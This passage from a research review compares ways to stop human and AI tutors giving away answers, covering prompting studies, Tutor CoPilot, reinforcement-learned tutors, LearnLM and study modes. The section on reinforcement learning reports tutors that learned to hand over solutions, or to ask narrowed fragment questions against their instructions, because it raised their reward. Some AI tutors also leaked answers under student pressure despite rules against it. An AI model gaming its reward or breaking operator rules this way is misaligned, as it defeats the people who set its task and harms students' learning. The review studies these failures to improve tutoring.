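Chi and colleagues tested such a substitute, after recording what tutors did without it. Their 11 tutors were nursing and biology students who knew the subject but had no experience or training as tutors. Each taught one eighth grader about the heart and blood vessels however they liked, using a text of 86 sentences. About a week later, the eighth graders answered 70 questions. Some were about facts stated in the text, and others were about health problems it didn't mention, such as why people feel dizzy when they suddenly stand up.

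Explanations made up 53% of what the tutors said, and only 15% of their statements invited a response. Students asked an average of 14 questions per session and tutors made 327 explanatory statements, so very little of the explaining was a reply to a student. The tutors started explaining about a third of the sentences in the text as soon as the page turned. Nobody had pressed them for an explanation, so they seem to have explained out of habit.

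Chi and colleagues then tested which kinds of statement were associated with learning, controlling for reading ability and prior knowledge. On the easier questions, students did better if they had said more in response to scaffolding and, to a lesser extent, if the tutor had explained more. On the harder questions, only students' unprompted comments on their own understanding were associated with doing better. Their replies to questions like "Did you understand that?" were not, which fits Graesser and colleagues' finding that weak students say yes about as often as strong ones.

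This analysis compared 14 kinds of statement across 11 students, so chance could easily have produced some of the links. Students who notice their own confusion may also be better learners whatever the tutor does. The experiment that followed is more informative because it changed the tutors' behaviour.

A week later, the same tutors each taught the same text to a new student. This time, the researchers asked them to hold back explanations, feedback and extra information, and to get the student talking. The tutors read about prompting and saw excerpts from sessions that used it. While teaching, they could consult a list of prompts such as "Could you explain or put this in your own words?"

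| Average per session | Tutors taught as they liked | Same tutors, told to prompt |
|---|---|---|
| All tutor statements | 621 | 178 |
| Tutor's explanations | 327 | 7 |
| Tutor's feedback | 94 | 44 |
| Tutor's scaffolding | 31 | 100 |
| All student statements | 206 | 375 |
| Length of session | 1.80 hours | 1.81 hours |

The tutors almost stopped explaining. About 73% of their prompts referred to the material, for instance by asking what the student thought a septum was, so they weren't just reading from the list. Nobody had taught them how to do this. Long exchanges in which they asked for deeper reasoning, such as why something matters or how it works, rose from about one per student to about four. These beginners could evidently scaffold already, but until then had spent most of their time explaining.

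The students learned about as much as those who had heard the explanations.

| Type of question | Correct after free teaching | Correct after prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Stated in the text | 64% | 65% |
| Combines several sentences | 45% | 46% |
| Needs a correct overall picture of circulation | 35% | 33% |
| Health problems not in the text | 31% | 41% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, but with 11 students in each group, only a very large difference would have been. The researchers didn't assign students to the two conditions at random, and the tutors had already taught the text once before they tried prompting. On a separate test of defining terms, the prompted students knew more beforehand (22% against 13%) but scored about the same as the others afterward (45% against 46%), so they gained less. Overall, prompting seems to have done no harm, and there is slight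 evidence that it helped students apply what they had learned.

Telling students the answer also helped somewhat. When tutors taught freely, they told nine students the answers to some of the questions on the later test. A week later, those nine earned 75% of the marks available on those questions, while the same tutors' prompted students earned 44%. Overall scores were similar, so the prompted students must have made up the difference on other questions. A test that covers only what a tutor explained will therefore make explaining look more effective than it is.

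Prompting may also suit strong readers better than weak ones, who may need the tutor's explanations. When tutors prompted instead of teaching freely, students read aloud from the text about eight times as much, and how much they learned depended heavily on how well they read. Reading scores had correlations of 0.65 to 0.86 with results on the four types of question, compared with −0.05 to 0.31 when tutors taught freely.

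Tutors who copy this method should explain less but keep giving feedback. The researchers asked for less of both, and a tutor who stops commenting on answers may leave mistakes uncorrected. The Pittsburgh physics tutors pointed out every error that students missed and still left much of the reasoning to the students.

A short briefing changed these tutors a lot, even though a whole course seems to have done little in San Diego. The prompting tutors had just received their instructions and had a list of things to say in front of them. They were also working with one student at a time, with no assignment due and nobody else waiting. Any of these differences could explain the result. Prompting did not make the sessions longer, which suggests that tutors don't always need extra time to hold back. However, the tutors knew that a session should last about two hours at most.

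### Asking tutors to be clear

Getting tutors to explain less doesn't necessarily help with false agreement, where the tutor has to say more about a mistake. Brummernhenrich and Jucks tried to influence how tutors respond to mistakes by changing how they thought about politeness. They advised some tutors to protect the student's face by not restricting their autonomy when explaining or correcting, and encouraged others to communicate clearly and explicitly.

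The tutors who had been encouraged to be clear used more direct moves, such as requests and hints. Unexpectedly, they also softened these moves with more politeness, so asking tutors to be direct need not make them rude. These tutors seem to have behaved like the Memphis algebra tutor who said no and then apologised.

The experiment compared two kinds of advice, so the gap may have come partly from the politeness advice making the other tutors less direct. Brummernhenrich and Jucks also leave open whether tutors normally avoid direct moves because they see them as threats to face. And tutors can give more hints and make more requests without correcting more mistakes. The result shows that advice can change how tutors talk, but not that students learn more or hear about more of their mistakes.

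### Suggestions during the session

A tutor who can't think of a good question in time could use a suggested one. In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) tested an AI aid that suggests replies to human tutors while they chat with a student. When the tutor presses a button, the program sends the last ten messages, with names removed, and the lesson topic to OpenAI's GPT-4. The model's instructions draw on what experienced teachers said when they thought aloud about responding to students. The tutor can edit a suggestion, ask for another, or choose a different strategy from a menu. The menu includes giving a similar problem, asking a simpler question, and giving the solution, so the tutor still decides whether to hold back the answer.

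The trial ran for two months in spring 2024, with 782 tutors from an online tutoring company. They taught mathematics to students in grades 3 to 8 who had all scored below grade level the year before, at nine schools in the southern United States. The researchers randomly chose about half the tutors to have access to the aid. The company had already trained all its tutors not to give answers away at once, so the trial tested what the aid added to that training.

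The main measure was the "exit ticket", a short test that students had to pass before moving on to the next lesson.

| Whose students | Passed without the aid | Passed with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| All tutors | 62% | 66% |
| Lowest-rated third of tutors | 56% | 65% |
| Least experienced third of tutors | 61% | 68% |

With the aid, the weaker tutors' students did at least as well as the better tutors' students did without it. Wang and colleagues estimate that the aid costs $20 per tutor per year, far less than most professional training. However, they found no significant improvement on mathematics tests at the end of the year. Two months may have been too short to improve test scores, but we can't tell from exit tickets alone whether the learning lasted.

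The effect on answer-giving was much less clear. The researchers used software to sort the tutors' messages by strategy, and first reported that tutors with the aid were less likely to give away the answer. In their revised analysis, which accounts for testing seven strategies at once, the odds that a message gave away an answer or explanation were about 5% lower with the aid, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.13). The odds that a tutor prompted the student to explain were 10% higher, and the odds of vague encouragement such as "That's a good try!" were 9% lower, both statistically significant differences.

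These changes are all small in practice. In a sample of messages that the researchers labelled, about 9% gave away an answer or explanation and 2% prompted the student to explain. Lowering the odds by 5% would reduce the 9% to about 8.6%, and raising them by 10% would increase the 2% to about 2.2%. The 9% also includes explanations that students may have needed.

Tutors holding back is therefore probably not the main reason students passed more exit tickets. In interviews, tutors valued the aid for its well-phrased explanations and clear definitions, for instance of the difference between a mean and a median. Better explanations could account for part of the gain.

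Students in the trial rated their tutors 4.74 out of 5 without the aid and about the same with it, which is slightly reassuring for tutors who worry about being liked. But the tutors' behaviour changed so little that the ratings are weak evidence of whether students would resent a tutor who really held back.

### Practice before the session

Scenario lessons let tutors practise difficult moments before they meet them. In the lessons Thomas and colleagues tested, a tutor reads about a situation, such as a student making an error, and says how they would respond and why. The lesson then presents the research-supported approach, and the tutor tries a similar situation.

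Tutors improved most at reacting to errors, from an average of 70% before the lesson to 87% after it. They also got better at finding out what a student knows (76% to 87%) and at giving effective praise (86% to 93%). The other three lessons made no significant difference, because the tutors had already scored at least 92% on them. *Do Tutors Learn from Equity Training and Can Generative AI Assess It?* (2024) cites earlier gains of about 20% from lessons on the same three skills.

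Thomas and colleagues went further than most research on tutor training by checking transcripts of real sessions. Tutors who did better in a training lesson also tended to use the skill it taught better with students, though the link was modest. After the lessons, the share of opportunities that tutors handled well rose from 65.5% to 68.1%. But the improvement looked like part of a gradual trend, so the tutors might have improved as much from experience alone. The researchers had no untrained group for comparison and did not study what the students learned.

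Another problem is that when a student made an error, the scoring gave tutors credit for asking the student to explain or think again, but none for giving the answer or pointing out the error directly. This discourages tutors from giving answers, but neither "No, the 3 needs multiplying too" nor "No, check the second term" would earn credit, even though the second leaves the student to work out the correction. Tutors who learn to avoid both may become vaguer about mistakes, which could encourage false agreement.

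Written scenarios also give tutors time to compose a reply, without the pressure of a student who groans, goes quiet or asks again. *TutorUp* (2025) describes a training system in which language models play students who are hard to engage, so that tutors can practise responding in a conversation and get feedback. A simulated student could also beg for the answer, which would give tutors more realistic practice at holding it back.

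### Feedback after the session

Software can also show tutors what they did in their own sessions. *Automated Feedback to Peer Tutors Increases Their Talk Moves and Learner Reasoning* (Demszky, Hicke and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,030 volunteer tutors, mostly high school students. The tutors led online groups of up to ten learners preparing for the mathematics part of the SAT, an American university entrance test.

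A third of the tutors received no feedback. The others received an automated report showing their share of the talking and up to three moments from their transcript that illustrated a recommended move, such as asking for learners' ideas. Some reports also included suggestions written by GPT-4 Turbo and an invitation to reflect. For half of the tutors who received reports, the learners also saw feedback on their own participation.

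Tutors who received reports asked for learners' ideas more often and built on them more, and learners explained more of their reasoning. These measures rose by 8% to 15%, and the pattern was the same in a second round of the course. Giving learners feedback as well had no detectable additional effect. The tutors' share of the talking did not change in any group, and it averaged 91.5% in the group without feedback.

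Tutors asked better questions but still did nearly all the talking. In interviews, they most often blamed this on learners not responding. The reports gave tutors more reasons to ask questions but didn't help them tolerate the silence afterwards. Some learners also said they preferred to listen, and in a group of ten, a learner can leave the question to someone else.

Feedback may do more in one-to-one sessions or while the session is still going on. Demszky and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a live display of who was talking raised students' share of one-to-one conversations by 13% to 14%. They also summarise trials with other kinds of teacher:

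- Mentors who received automated feedback talked 5% less and built on students' ideas 10% more.
- Instructors in a large online course built on students' ideas 13% more.
- School teachers asked 20% more questions that focused on students' thinking, but nothing else about their teaching changed.

These trials give good evidence that feedback changes how teachers invite students to think. But a tutor can improve on all of these measures and still give the answer at the end. Students also don't always learn more when the tutor talks less. In a pilot on the same SAT platform, feedback to both tutors and learners raised practice test scores and increased the tutors' share of the talking.

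### Which practices have the best evidence

The table ranks the practices by how strong the evidence is that they improve tutoring, strongest first. Randomised trials with many tutors count for more than small or uncontrolled studies, and measured learning counts for more than a change in what tutors say.

| Practice | Effect on tutors | Effect on students' learning |
|---|---|---|
| AI suggestions during the session | Slightly more prompting; no clear fall in answer-giving | More students passed short tests; no significant gain at the end of the year |
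| Automated feedback after the session | More questions and more use of students' ideas, in several trials | More reasoning aloud, which is only an indirect sign of learning |
| A list of prompts to use instead of explaining | Explanations almost disappeared, but among only 11 tutors | About the same as with explanations |
| Advice to be clear and explicit | More direct and more polite | Not shown |
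| Written scenarios | Better answers in lessons; any effect on real sessions is uncertain | Not studied |
| A rule against giving answers | Most tutors in San Diego still gave solutions | Not studied |

The list of prompts should rank higher if a programme's main aim is to stop tutors from giving away answers. It is the only practice here that made tutors tell students much less, and it takes almost no effort to try. The larger trials changed how often tutors used particular moves by 20% at most, and their benefits to students may have come from something other than tutors holding back answers.

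None of these studies compared students who pressed for the answer with students who didn't. The tutors Chi and colleagues briefed were breaking a habit of explaining. No one knows whether a list of prompts would still work with a student who has an assignment due that night and has already asked for the answer twice.

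## Which of these practices carry over to AI tutors?

Most of the practices programmes have tried with human tutors have a rough counterpart for AI tutors. Researchers have tested some of these counterparts on simulated students who keep asking for the answer, which the studies of human tutors did not do. These tests are therefore better evidence about how tutors respond to pressure, but weaker evidence about how much students learn, because many of them involved no real students.

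### Rules, planning and checking

A rule against giving answers seems to have had little effect in San Diego, and it has about as little effect on many AI tutors. All eight tutors that Zhao and colleagues tested had such a rule, but six still gave the answer to the most persistent simulated student in about 70% or more of conversations.

The researchers then tested two added safeguards separately. With planning, the tutor wrote out its reasoning before each reply. With checking, a second model looked for the answer in each draft and a third removed it. The table shows how often the tutor revealed the answer.

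| Tutor | Simulated student | Rule only | Rule and planning | Rule and checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Prewritten messages | 40% | 10% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Prewritten messages | 46% | 2% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Prewritten messages | 75% | 22% | 49% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | More persistent | 34% | 3% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | More persistent | 70% | 3% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | More persistent | 80% | 8% | 8% |
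| Qwen2.5-7B | More persistent | 82% | 38% | 61% |

Both safeguards worked well for every model except Qwen2.5-7B, which had also leaked the most without them. Zhao and colleagues think the safeguards depend on how well a model can reason about a reply and revise it. Checking, for example, fails if the second model misses the answer or the third leaves it in. Size alone can't explain the difference, because Llama-3.1-8B is hardly bigger than Qwen2.5-7B and did much better.

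Planning and checking don't seem to have stopped leaks by making the tutor useless. Zhao and colleagues' milder student worked out the answer from the tutor's hints about as often with planning (61% to 73% of conversations) or checking (66% to 76%) as with the rule alone (61% to 75%).

Checking an AI tutor's drafts resembles Tutor CoPilot, software that suggested replies to human tutors and barely changed how often they gave answers. But the human tutors could choose whether to request a suggestion or use it, whereas all of the AI tutor's drafts went through the checker. A tutoring programme could hardly have someone approve everything a human tutor says before the student hears it.

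The checker, like the researchers' measure of leaks, detects only the final answer, so it misses question-narrowing and false agreement. Planning also helped less in programming, where a tutor can give away a solution in pieces. It reduced Qwen2.5-7B's leaks to the persistent student from 88% to 10% on multiple-choice questions, but only from 88% to 41% on programming tasks.

### A briefing on what to do instead

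Chi and colleagues briefed human tutors and gave them a list of prompts to use instead of explaining, and the tutors almost stopped explaining. AI tutors also respond well to a briefing. When Zhang and colleagues explained to models the trade-off between too much and too little help, the models became far more likely to ask capable students to do more.

*The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) repeated the comparison on 100 moments from the same benchmark, with a different simulated student. On a scale from 0 to 1, the briefing raised the score for avoiding excessive help from 0.67 to 0.97 for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 0.75 to 0.94 for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Both models also became much more likely to push a student who was ready for harder work.

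The briefing described what the benchmark would reward, so some improvement is unsurprising. Zhang and colleagues also found that briefed models relied on a fairly narrow set of moves. The simulated students imitated children from ordinary sessions, not students determined to get the answer. Like the results from Chi and colleagues' tutors, these results show that a briefing can change a habit of helping too much, but they don't show that the change would last when students press for answers.

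### Practice with simulated students

AI tutors can practise on far more students than any human trainee can. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B as a tutor by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring replies more likely, as in the last step of preference training. Llama-3.1-8B played the student, and the two models worked on mathematics problems that the student could solve alone between 1% and 60% of the time.

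After each conversation, the student tried the problem again several times. Other language models judged whether the tutor had revealed the solution and whether its guidance had been helpful. The score for the whole conversation was

reward = *s* + (*p* − 1) × λ,

where *s* is the share of the student's later attempts that were correct, and *p* is 1 if all the judges approved and 0 if any of them objected. The researchers chose λ, the penalty for a conversation that failed.

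Suppose a tutor states the answer, the student then gets it right every time, and the judges object. With a penalty of 0.75, the tutor's reward is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. If the tutor instead gives hints that the judges approve of, and the student is right 40% of the time, the reward is 0.4, so training favours the hints. With a penalty of 0.5, the reward for stating the answer would be 0.5, so training would favour stating the answer.

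The table shows how some of the trained tutors did on 500 new problems.

| Tutor | Rise in the student's success (percentage points) | Conversations in which the tutor revealed the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Trained with no penalty | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| Penalty of 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| Penalty of 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

When the tutor was scored only on the student's success, it learned to give the solution almost every time. Tutors with a low penalty for leaks also asked questions such as "2+3=?", even when their instructions told them not to give fragments of the answer. They narrowed questions this way without any pressure from students, because it raised their score. A larger penalty generally reduced leaks, but a penalty of 1 led to more leaks (18.4%) than a penalty of 0.75.

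TutorRL-7B, which came from this project, does much worse when the student presses for the answer. It revealed the answer in 75% of Zhao and colleagues' conversations with prewritten pressure, but in only 17% of those with their milder student.

The obvious explanation is that the tutor had practised only with a cooperative student. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the tutor tries during practice, so if no student ever pleads or invents a reason, the tutor is never rewarded for resisting or penalised for giving in. The written scenarios for human tutors have the same weakness.

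However, TutorRL-7B also did badly when Macina and colleagues tested it without pressure. Their simulated student was based on the same model that TutorRL-7B had practised with, yet it handed over the solution in 83% of conversations, compared with 93% for the untrained model. Their standard was stricter, since it also counted tutors that left the student only a trivial step, and their conversations could be longer. Even so, the training may not have carried over well to new conditions, including pressure.

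Training two copies of the same tutor, one with cooperative students and one with students who pressure it, would help distinguish between these explanations. Zhao and colleagues propose using their persistent student for tests, but it could also serve as a practice partner. They also mention a 2025 project in which Yuan and colleagues trained tutors on conversations involving emotional pressure and students who made little effort.

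Practising with a wider variety of students may not teach an AI tutor to resist pressure if none of them applies any. *PEARL* (2026) describes a tutor that practises with simulated students who differ in how much they know and how they think. The tutor also loses points for unnecessarily long conversations. This penalty could discourage pointless questions, but it could also reward the tutor for giving up on a slow student, much as a long queue of students might encourage a human tutor to do.

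### Testing what the student can do alone

Macina and colleagues identify a flaw in the earlier reward. After the conversation, the simulated student retried the same problem while it could still see what the tutor had said, so a tutor that had stated the answer was almost certain to receive the full reward for the student's success. Only the penalty discouraged tutors from stating the answer.

Their new training method, called Eduardo, tests the student on a similar problem with different numbers or a different story. It also hides everything the tutor said, so the student can use only what it wrote itself. The score depends on how much the student improved relative to how much it could have improved:

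gain = (after − before) / (1 − before).

A student who could solve 40% of such problems before the conversation and 55% afterwards has a gain of 0.15/0.6, or 0.25. If the student does no better, the score is just the change, which is zero or negative. Whatever the gain, the tutor must also pass checks that everything it says is correct and that it doesn't give away the solution.

The new test alone did not stop the tutor from giving away solutions. A small tutor model trained without the two checks gave away the solution in 61% of conversations, compared with 31% for the same model trained with them. The student's gain was almost identical, at 0.23 without the checks and 0.25 with them. Giving away the solution no longer increased the tutor's reward, but it didn't reduce it either, so training did not discourage it.

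That result depends on how the simulated student learns. It gained about as much from copying an answer as from working one out, but the Turkish students who seem to have copied from GPT Base did worse on their exam. Testing real students might therefore have penalised a tutor for giving away answers, even without a separate rule, but training a tutor on thousands of real students' mistakes would be slow and hard to justify.

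The best Eduardo tutor and the model it was trained from both handed over the solution in 9% of conversations. Training changed the tutor's other behavior more. In replays of real sessions, explanations fell from 18.5% of its moves to 3.9%, and supplying answers fell from 15.5% to 2.2%. Requests for the student to justify an answer rose from 9.0% to 21.8%.

The tutor also stopped asking students to work independently. Each practice conversation covered only one problem, so the tutor was never rewarded for preparing students to manage the next few alone. It learned to provide scaffolding, which is supposed to be temporary, but not to withdraw it.

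### LearnLM and its human supervisors

LearnLM is Google's family of models trained for teaching. Google's technical report, *LearnLM* (2024), focuses on getting the model to follow instructions about how to teach. An AI tutor must be able to do this to keep to a rule against giving answers. Google has since built LearnLM's abilities into its general Gemini models.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports a trial in five British schools in which LearnLM was instructed to help students find their own mistakes without revealing the answer. The model received the question, the student's wrong answer and an explanation of the likely misconception. Seventeen experienced teachers supervised it.

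The teachers sent 76.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged or with one or two characters altered, often to remove an emoji. A later review found only five factual errors. The most common reason for editing a draft (44.3% of edits) was to adjust the pace so that students didn't become exasperated. LearnLM would keep asking why an answer was right after the student had found it and wanted to move on. One teacher said that "quite often the students just got frustrated" and lost interest in the question.

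Zhao and colleagues' automated checker looked for tutors that gave away too much. These human supervisors mostly dealt with tutors that kept pressing a question. Some supervisors may have given in to students themselves, since a student who says "I know what I'm doing" can be wrong. But they could also tell when another question wouldn't help, which a checker that searches for the answer can't do.

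Supervised LearnLM sessions worked at least as well as sessions with a human tutor alone. Students got the first question of the next topic right 66.2% of the time after a supervised LearnLM session, compared with 60.7% after a session with a human tutor and 56.2% after a prewritten hint. The estimated advantage over human tutors was 5.5 percentage points, with a plausible range from a 1.4-point disadvantage to a 12.4-point advantage. The trial can't show how students would have done with LearnLM's unedited drafts.

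### Correcting a mistake without sounding cold

When researchers advised human tutors to be clear, the tutors became both more direct and more polite. Kasneci and Kasneci want AI tutors to meet a similar standard, which they call "kind-but-correct". They suggest that the remedy should depend on the kind of pressure. A tutor that gives in when a student uses advanced terms needs to keep to the level of the course. One that gives in when a student cites class notes needs a way to handle conflicting sources, and one that gives in when a student pleads needs to show sympathy while keeping the correction. They did not test any of these remedies.

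Eduardo's training comes closer to a test, because a conversation failed if the tutor confirmed a student's mistake. Judges rated the factual accuracy of the smallest version's mid-conversation replies at 3.79 out of 5, up from 2.90 before training. The largest version hardly changed on the same measure (4.12 to 4.15), and its rating over whole conversations fell from 4.77 to 4.56. These ratings cover every kind of factual error, and the students did not plead for agreement, so the ratings are weak evidence about false agreement under pressure.

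The training also did not make the tutor more encouraging. Affirmations made up about 2% of its moves before and after, because the reward gave no credit for encouragement. Macina and colleagues list this as a shortcoming and suggest rewarding rapport as well. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, training models to be warmer made them less accurate, so a reward for rapport might bring back false agreement unless the accuracy check is strict.

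An AI tutor could also write the correction first and adjust the tone afterwards. The British supervisors did something similar when they edited LearnLM's drafts, and 19.5% of their edits changed the tone or persona. One model could write the correction, a second could make it warmer, and a third could check that it still marks the student's answer as wrong. None of the studies here tested such a design with a student who says "Please say it's right."

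### Study modes

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have added modes to their chatbots that guide students through a problem instead of just giving the answer. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports on a randomised trial of Google's version, Guided Learning, with 1,763 junior secondary students in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. Teachers used the mode in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks.

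Guided Learning raised mathematics results by 0.258 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 60th percentile. This estimate covers all students who had access, 69% of whom used it. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) reports that the trial took place in 12 schools with support from the education ministry. Teachers used the mode in lessons, so the benefit may have come from extra explanations, practice or the teachers' planning as much as from withholding answers.

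*Beyond Access* (2026) compares guided and unrestricted use of a chatbot in a university statistics course. On the last of three quizzes taken without help, guided users averaged about 16 points more than unrestricted users and 23 more than students who used no chatbot. They also scored about 14 points higher than either group on the final exam, but that difference could be due to chance. The study grouped students by how they behaved, so the guided users may have been more conscientious to begin with.

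Other recent trials show that AI can help students learn without showing which way of responding to them is best:

- *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students preparing for the GRE, a graduate admissions test, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated videos. AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains, although the AI tutors had little guidance beyond one prompt for planning lessons and another for teaching them.
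- *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) followed 7,200 students over three semesters. Instructors designed AI tools for their own courses, and students learned more, as measured by supervised exams.

Training a study mode also can't prevent a student who gets tired of its questions from opening an ordinary chat and asking for the answer there. Students have always been able to ask a friend instead of a tutor, but the friend may not know the answer. A developer could therefore eliminate leaks in study mode without reducing the number of answers students get.

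### A record of what each student has seen

Wood's contingent rule requires a tutor to remember how much help a student needed last time. A human tutor who sees the same student every week will remember some of it, but an AI tutor may start each session with no record of the last one. A student can then piece together a solution over several sessions, even if no single reply reveals much of it.

In *Leaks by Installments*, Muttineni, Narayan and David (2026) propose keeping a record for each student. Before the tutor sends a reply, a program works out which steps the student could complete using everything they have already seen. If those steps include the final answer or more than half of the solution, the program replaces the reply with a guiding question. Steps the student has already done correctly don't count towards this limit, so a student who is making progress can keep getting help.

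In tests with two small models, the record reduced leaks through practice problems nearly identical to the assigned one, from 58% to 8% for one model and from 100% to 18% for the other. But when the simulated student asked for one piece of the solution at a time, the record did no better than a simpler check that covered only the current session. In both cases, simulated students who were trying honestly still finished 98% of the problems.

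The tests used 60 short word problems and scripted students, so the record still needs testing with real students. It is also unclear whether the record should prevent the tutor from giving worked solutions to similar problems. These can be leaks, but research on worked examples supports giving them to beginners. Muttineni and colleagues point out that Kadir's safeguard, which checks a single conversation, allows them. A teacher might want to allow them for a student who is new to the topic and block them during graded homework, but the record can't distinguish these cases.

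### Withholding the solution from the tutor

A developer can leave the solution out of an AI tutor's instructions, as Tompkins and colleagues did in the cybersecurity course, so that the tutor can't copy it into a reply. A school can't withhold a solution this way from a human tutor who already knows how to solve the problem.

Leaving the solution out of a tutor's instructions protects the answer only if the model can't work it out, and current models can solve most school problems. None of the tutors in Macina and colleagues' study received the solution, but Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose model, revealed it in 98% of conversations before training. Muttineni and colleagues also left the solution out of their tutors' instructions. Without a safeguard, their two models gave the answer in 67% and 75% of attempts when a simulated student pressed for it directly.

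Leaving the solution out can also make the tutor worse at correcting mistakes, as GPT Base's errors in the Turkish study suggest. Newer models make fewer errors, but a tutor that misinterprets the problem may still confirm a wrong answer or reject a right one.

A compromise is to give the solution only to the checker, which can then compare each draft with it to catch leaks and any mistakes the tutor has let pass. Similarly, in Macina and colleagues' training, the program that runs the practice has the solution and the tutor doesn't. With real students, the tutor would still need to know a good deal about the problem. One way to provide that knowledge, as in LearnLM's instructions, is to explain the student's likely misconception to the tutor.

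### The risk of a tutor that never tells

Safeguards against revealing solutions can leave a tutor that does little to help students. In Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' test, LearnLM 2.0 Flash revealed the solution in only 0.9% of conversations, but the student's success rate rose by just 4.3 percentage points. The researchers suspect that LearnLM withholds too much from students who need direct help. When they trained their own tutor only for the judges' approval, and not for the student's success, it revealed the solution in 3.4% of conversations and raised the success rate by only 7.6 points.

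This comparison is somewhat unfair to LearnLM. The student could still see the tutor's words when it tried the problem again, so tutors that gave answers had an advantage. The British supervisors' edits are better evidence that LearnLM could persist too long, because the supervisors were responding to real students.

Stricter limits can also hurt students who aren't trying to get out of the work. In a simulation by Muttineni and colleagues, honest but weak students finished 94.0% of problems when the tutor could reveal up to half of the remaining solution. Lowering the limit to a quarter blocked some requests for the answer, but it also reduced the share of problems these students finished to 85.9%.

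Some students learn well from a chatbot with no limits on what it can tell them. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 undergraduates spent up to 35 minutes learning about an unfamiliar technical topic and writing an essay on it. Students who could use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test immediately afterwards and 3.9 points higher on a test a week later. No one could use AI during either test.

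Among students who used the chatbot, 61% mainly worked with it, often asking it to explain ideas, while 9% had it do the work for them. Most of the others did both. The gains lasted for students who used it as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them. Students chose how to use it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, if the chatbot had refused to explain anything in order to stop the few who wanted their essays written, most of these students would have lost help they used.

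An AI tutor can instead have a rule for when to stop withholding help, like the one that made Hou and colleagues' programming tutors concede when a learner gave up. Students could abuse such a rule by saying "I give up" just to get the answer, so a developer might also require a real attempt at the step first. The student in the invented algebra lesson had already written 2x + 3 = 14, so they would qualify for an explanation of why the 3 needs multiplying too.
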